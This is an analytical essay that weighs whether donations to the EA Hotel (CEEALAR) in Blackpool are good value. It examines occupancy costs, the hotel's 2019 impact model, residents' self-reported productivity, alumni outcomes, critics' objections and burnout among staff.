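Filling rooms with grantees also lowers the average cost per resident. If the hotel has 27 places and an extra resident costs £10 a day, raising occupancy from 56% to its target of 80% would cut the cost of a resident-year from about £11,000 to £8,800. The relevant cost for a donor depends on what the gift would change. Supporting one more grantee in an empty room costs about £3,650 a year, but if the hotel would close without the donation, the full average cost applies.

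Colbourn wanted to fill the hotel with guests who paid nothing, and to take paying guests only if the hotel's finances required it. As an extreme case, he calculated in 2018 that eight people paying £825 a month would support eight free guests and the manager. Because rooms would stand empty between short stays, he expected a smaller saving in practice, perhaps 10–35% of the cost of each free guest if half the rooms went to people paying a 50% markup. At 2024 costs and the minimum rate, paying guests would have to fill about 19 of the 27 places all year for the hotel to break even, leaving eight for grantees.

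It has never come close to that. According to CEEALAR, guests and alumni supplied about 7.4% of the hotel's funding in 2023. Based on that year's income, this was roughly £13,700, which is what one patron would pay for fifteen months.

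## Does the model produce enough good work to justify the money?

The hotel has probably enabled some useful work that would otherwise have happened later or not at all, but nobody has measured how much. Almost all the evidence comes from residents' own accounts, with no comparison group. A donor's answer therefore depends mainly on how good they expect a typical resident's work to be and whether they could have found the best residents without the hotel.

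### The case for it

The chance to live cheaply while working on a project matters most to people who have neither savings nor a record that funders recognise. One supporter in 2019, an unemployed software developer with no effective altruist friends nearby, had almost stopped working on altruistic projects for lack of encouragement. An organiser of London's effective altruism group saw the hotel as free insurance for people who run out of money between projects, and would have found moving there less embarrassing than moving back in with their parents.

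Residents also learn from each other. In testimonials on CEEALAR's *Our Alumni*, Morgan describes winning a large grant after hearing about it only because everyone else at the hotel was applying. A charity incubation programme had rejected Onicah before her stay. After six months at the hotel, she applied again and got through all the recruitment stages.

The financial argument is "hits-based giving", which means funding many uncertain projects in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the money spent on all of them. The EA Hotel told donors in 2019 that it expected a handful of residents to account for most of its value. If that's right, mediocre work from a typical resident isn't much evidence against the hotel. But the claim is also hard to test, because a few unremarkable years could pass whether or not large successes were still to come.

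### The 2019 model

In 2019 the hotel's staff tried to put the case into a formula. They imagined a donor choosing between the hotel and an established effective altruism organisation that would spend the money on hiring. The hotel's value relative to that organisation was:

(cost of a hire ÷ cost of a resident) × (value a resident adds ÷ value a hire adds)

What someone "adds" is the value of their work minus the value of what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a resident costs £6,000 a year and a hire costs £60,000, so the same money pays for ten residents or one hire. The £60,000 is a round number that someone with a booking at the hotel made up for the 2019 post *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*.

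The staff then subtracted what the residents would have done without the hotel. Of 20 residents, 15 would have worked on the same projects while supporting themselves with part-time jobs. Three would have had ordinary jobs outside the movement, one would have looked for other opportunities, and one would have worked on making AI more capable, which the staff counted as harmful. The staff guessed that this alternative work would have been worth five sixths as much for the same effort, and residents reported getting 2.2 times as much done at the hotel. Dividing five sixths by 2.2 gives 38%, so the hotel would be responsible for the other 62% of a resident's work.

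Ten residents at 62% add as much as 6.2 people whose work would not otherwise exist. The hotel is therefore the better use of money if an average resident's work is worth at least 16% of a hire's, assuming the hire would have achieved nothing elsewhere. If the hire would have done half as much good in another job, the threshold drops to 8%. If a hire still costs £60,000, using the hotel's 2024 costs raises the 16% threshold to between 27% and 30%.

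The result depends on the weakest input, the ratio of the value of a resident's project to that of a hire's. The staff found this ratio nearly impossible to estimate, so they asked donors to use their intuition and suggested only that it was obviously between 0.01 and 100. The threshold of 0.16 falls well inside that range, so whether a donor finds the hotel better value depends on how highly they already think of the residents.

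The 2.2 figure is also uncertain. When staff asked about productive hours, residents estimated an average of 40 a week at the hotel and 29 otherwise, a ratio of only 1.4. Using that ratio cuts the hotel's share of the work from 62% to 40% and raises the original threshold from 16% to 25%. But the 29 hours may include paid work, in which case 2.2 could be more accurate for the projects themselves.

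The staff added a bonus for contacts, assuming that the value of someone's work rises with the logarithm of the number of people they know. Residents gained about 21 contacts on average, which by this formula would make someone who already knew 30 people about 15% more effective, but someone who knew 200 only 2% more effective. The formula comes from a rule of thumb about networks, and the staff had no data showing that it applied to researchers. They planned to simulate a range of assumptions in a second part, which seems never to have appeared.

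### Ten untested people or one proven one

The prize post gave readers a choice between one researcher who had met a leading organisation's hiring standard and ten who hadn't. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of being as good as the one, and those who aren't do neither good nor harm, the two options are equally good. The break-even chance rises to 16% if the staff's figures are used to account for what the residents would have done anyway.

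Peter McCluskey, who had invested in start-ups and donated to young charities, won the $100 with 33 votes. He was moderately confident that one well-vetted researcher was better than ten people chosen at random. He expected the top 5% of new charities to be more than ten times as valuable as the average, and he could easily imagine that the hotel mainly attracted people who weren't good enough for a top organisation.

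McCluskey's figure can also support the hotel. If the top 5% are worth ten times the average, they produce half of all the value. A donor who can recognise them should fund only them, but other donors have to fund many people to include a few of them. McCluskey thought he could sometimes spot unusual competence early, and had funded a little-known organisation largely on his impression of one person there. Few donors have that kind of access to the hotel's residents, whereas its staff live alongside them.

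One reader answered him with the example of Y Combinator, which makes small investments in many start-ups and can learn from the results which founders tend to succeed. The hotel could do the same if it kept good records of what happened to its guests, but it lost touch with many of the early ones.

### What residents say about their productivity

The hotel used the 2.2 figure to argue that it was already making a large difference to the median resident. But 2.2 is an average, which a few high answers can raise. If 16 of the 20 residents had said 1.5 and the other four had said 5, the average would be 2.2. Residents also interpreted the question differently. Some compared staying at the hotel with funding the same project themselves, and others with doing different work altogether.

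CEEALAR later said that about 80% of guests felt significantly more productive, but this doesn't show how much more they produced. In late 2025 it reported a 106% increase in residents' productivity, just over double what they would otherwise have managed. It also reported that 89% rated their stay as more impactful than EA Global, the movement's main conference. That comparison isn't very informative, because a stay of several weeks ought to have more impact than a weekend conference.

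The way CEEALAR now collects this evidence probably inflates the answers. CEEALAR tells residents in its *End of Stay Report*, the form they fill in before leaving, that it needs their answers as evidence to secure continued funding. Most people who have just had months of cheap or free accommodation will want to help. They also have to guess how much they would have done somewhere else, and someone who was lonely and unemployed before arriving may assume they would have stayed that way.

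Some guests make smaller claims. Alexandra, who stayed for a month, estimated that she gained at least eight productive hours a week. If she worked 40 hours a week at the hotel, that is about a quarter more than she would have done at home.

A fair test would compare residents with similar people who didn't stay. Brendon Wong, commenting on the prize post, suggested following up applicants whom the hotel had turned down. CEEALAR could go further and choose between borderline applicants by lottery when it has more of them than rooms. In late 2025 it was planning to contact alumni after 6, 12 and 24 months, which would reduce its reliance on memory but wouldn't provide a comparison group.

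### What happened to former guests

In 2023, CEEALAR's operations manager roughly estimated that at least 100 of about 200 known past guests were still working on effective altruist causes. A third of those (about 33 people) had had no alternative to the hotel. About ten of the 200 held high-impact roles.

By October 2023 the hotel had spent roughly £700,000, not counting the purchase of its buildings. This estimate adds the £110,400 it reported for its first eighteen months, the spending listed in *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, and an allowance for the gap between them. That is about £21,000 for each of the 33, or £70,000 for each of the ten high-impact roles. If the hotel was decisive for only a third of those roles, the cost per role rises to about £210,000. Even that could be good value for a career of ten or twenty years, but it would be poor value if the role lasted a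 year or if "high-impact" overstated its importance.

The estimate is probably too high, because former guests who are still in the movement are easier to track. If another 100 had lost touch and only a fifth of them still did this kind of work, the overall share would be 40%. People who move to Blackpool for an altruistic project are also unusually committed already, so many would have stayed in the field anyway.

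CEEALAR's trustees consider it appropriate for 50% of grantees to go on to careers that benefit the public. In its report for the year to October 2024, CEEALAR gave this as a target to maintain but didn't give the share it had achieved. It said grantees' AI safety work had later been published but didn't name any of it, and it does not appear to have issued a list of research from 2025 or 2026. Its alumni page describes 23 of the well over a hundred people who have stayed since January 2023. Being listed is optional, and most entries describe what people worked on at the hotel rather than the results.

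ML4Good is CEEALAR's best candidate for a large success. According to CEEALAR, the people who organised ML4Good's British AI safety bootcamp met at the hotel and ran it with the hotel's support. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, which by late 2025 had an 18-month grant to run 18 bootcamps. If the organisers would not have met otherwise, ML4Good could justify several years of the hotel's costs, depending on what its students go on to do.

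### Linda Linsefors

Linsefors interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, then went home to Sweden, where she struggled to continue her research alone. She moved to Blackpool to work among people with similar interests. The EA Hotel published her story in a fundraising appeal in late 2019.

At the hotel she studied for more hours and found collaborators, which led to two posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research. Other residents supported her emotionally, and her mental health improved enough that she trusted herself to organise events. She ran two AI safety workshops and an "unconference", where the participants set the programme. The hotel provided the venue and its cook made the food, so each event took less work.

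According to the appeal, without the hotel she would have stayed in Sweden and worked at about 30% of her Blackpool rate, and none of the events would have happened. By that estimate, the hotel made her about 3.3 times as productive, well above the average gain that residents reported. But the appeal also says she "rediscovered" the joy of organising, which suggests she had organised before and might eventually have done so again elsewhere.

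Her account has some support from an anonymous mathematics graduate who was staying at the hotel and found her events useful for giving talks and testing ideas. A survey of individual productivity would partly miss this kind of benefit, because one resident's better year also improved another's.

She also gave detailed feedback to RAISE, a charity developing an AI safety course. RAISE had 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff before it moved to the hotel and 4.3 afterwards, and its output rose fourfold. The hotel kept RAISE going for an extra eight months, but the charity closed after consulting the EA Long Term Future Fund, which pays for work meant to improve humanity's long-run future. The hotel called this a valuable lesson for the people involved. A sceptic could reply that the cheap rooms had helped several people spend longer on a project that was going to fail.

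### Vollmer's objections

Jonas Vollmer, who helped run the Effective Altruism Foundation, had a similar worry when Colbourn announced the hotel in 2018. He thought that people with strong new projects could very probably find a donor, and would gain more from living in London, Oxford or the Bay Area. The hotel might then fill with people whose projects other funders had rejected. He was especially concerned about harm, since the first bad project in a field can damage it more than another good one helps. For example, a clumsy early protest for AI regulation might do more harm than a careful policy project could prevent.

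John Maxwell, who was about to move in, replied that EA Grants, a fund run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, had rejected about 95% of its applicants. He doubted that anyone could reliably pick the best 33 projects out of 722. He also expected residents to notice risks in each other's work that someone living alone would miss. Vollmer answered the first point by saying that funders could fund more of the rejected projects without asking anyone to move to Blackpool.

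Peer review at the hotel is probably weaker than Maxwell hoped. Vollmer noted in 2019 that people often ignore criticism when they have put a lot into a project or want to save face. Another commenter thought that residents had an incentive to be nice to each other, and that they would learn more from a job or course with proper supervision. At the time, the manager gave each guest about 15 minutes of feedback a week.

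The hotel took the risk of harm seriously enough to ask for Vollmer's advice. Replying to him on *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, the hotel described a plan to score projects from −5 to +5 and hold a special discussion of any project that an assessor scored at −1 or below. Vollmer welcomed the changes. Neither side named a resident's project that had done serious damage, and much of the work was private study, which can do little harm.

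Vollmer's argument about hubs is harder to answer. He said that when talented people are scarcer than money, he would rather get $100,000 worth of impact for $25,000 than $50,000 worth for $4,000.

| | Hub | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $25,000 | $4,000 |
| Impact per person | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Impact minus cost | $75,000 | $46,000 |
| Impact per dollar | $4 | $12.50 |
| Impact from a $100,000 budget | $400,000 (4 people) | $1,250,000 (25 people) |

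If a funder has only one suitable person and plenty of money, the hub is better. Moving that person there costs another $21,000 and produces another $50,000 of impact, which is worthwhile unless the funder can get more than about $2.40 of impact per dollar elsewhere. If the funder has $100,000 and can find 25 equally good people, the hotel produces three times as much impact as the hub.

These numbers were only an illustration, and the real gap in cost is much smaller. In late 2025 CEEALAR put its costs at roughly half those of London. If moving to London doubled someone's impact, a funder would get the same impact per pound in either place. The Home Office's minimums for students suggest that London costs only about one and a half times as much, in which case the same doubling would give a funder more impact per pound in London. But Vollmer gave no evidence for the doubling, and it seems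 unlikely for someone who mostly reads and writes alone.

Two responses to CEEALAR, which asked in 2025 for advice on its planned fellowship, also support Maxwell's view that selective programmes turn away capable people. One reader wanted more places where people who had narrowly missed getting into MATS, a competitive AI safety research programme, could prove themselves. A representative of MATS agreed and offered to help set up a version in Blackpool.

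### Fund the best residents, or charge them all

Aaron Gertler, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, suggested in 2019 that a donor with $10,000 could pick the guest with the most promising project and offer them the money. Another commenter wondered why donors shouldn't leave the choice to professional grantmakers, since the hotel's short biographies gave too little information to decide.

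The hotel replied that somebody first had to gather these people in one place, and compared a donation to buying a share of a venture capital portfolio instead of researching each start-up. Before it became a charity, it also offered donors a more selective option, in which a sponsor paying £500 a month could name a room and perhaps reserve it for one cause. Gertler's approach is probably better for a donor who knows the field well, but it could easily waste more than it saved for one who would need a week to assess a single resident.

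Wong thought the hotel should charge residents the full cost of their stay. He calculated that 13 weeks of work at $15 an hour before tax would pay for a year there, and people who couldn't manage that could ask a grantmaker to cover it. He added that residents who could live free with parents or friends were using up the movement's money for no reason.

The hotel answered that it could never have started if it had charged everyone from the beginning. It already asked people with a salary or more than two years of savings to pay cost price, on trust. It was reluctant to tighten this rule in case people with very little money felt obliged to pay and didn't apply. That is a good reason to subsidise people who are short of money, but it doesn't answer Wong's point that grantmakers might be better at choosing them. His proposal would also make the hotel depend on its guests' success with funders,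 when its main purpose is to help people funders overlook.

### Why institutions hesitated

Vipul Naik, who gave £3,200 in March 2019, thought large funders were worried about their reputations, because the hotel supported so many projects that one bad one could embarrass them. Individual donors faced less of this risk. Naik expected institutions to wait for a longer track record, which he thought made early gifts from individuals more important. He was also reassured that Colbourn had put so much of his own money into the hotel.

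A member of the hotel's staff thought the best argument against it was the risk to the effective altruism movement's reputation. On this view, the movement needs to win over academics, who judge it by the average quality of its organisations, and the hotel would probably lower that average. A critic pointed out that many residents were studying on their own, which people outside the movement would usually call unemployment.

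Large funders may also have held back for more ordinary reasons. Commenters had heard that EA Grants was short of staff or wanted to audit the hotel first, and the hotel mentioned one or two unspecified "sticking points". Large funders did eventually support it.

### The strain on staff

The surveys of residents leave out the staff. Colbourn's original job description helps explain the repeated burnout among them. He wanted one live-in manager to handle the accounts, shopping, cooking, cleaning, events and morale for 16 guests, with some part-time help. The manager also lives with the people they have to assess and sometimes ask to leave.

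The fellowship, hackathons, mentoring and alumni surveys planned for 2026 could add to staff workload. CEEALAR promised more wellbeing support for residents in the same plans, but did not mention any for staff.

Running the hotel also takes time that its staff could have spent on other useful work. With two staff and about 16 grantees, as in 2024, each year of a staff member's time supports eight resident-years. If those residents really do twice as much as they would elsewhere, they gain four years of work. If they instead gain eight hours in a 40-hour week, as Alexandra did, they gain 1.6 years.
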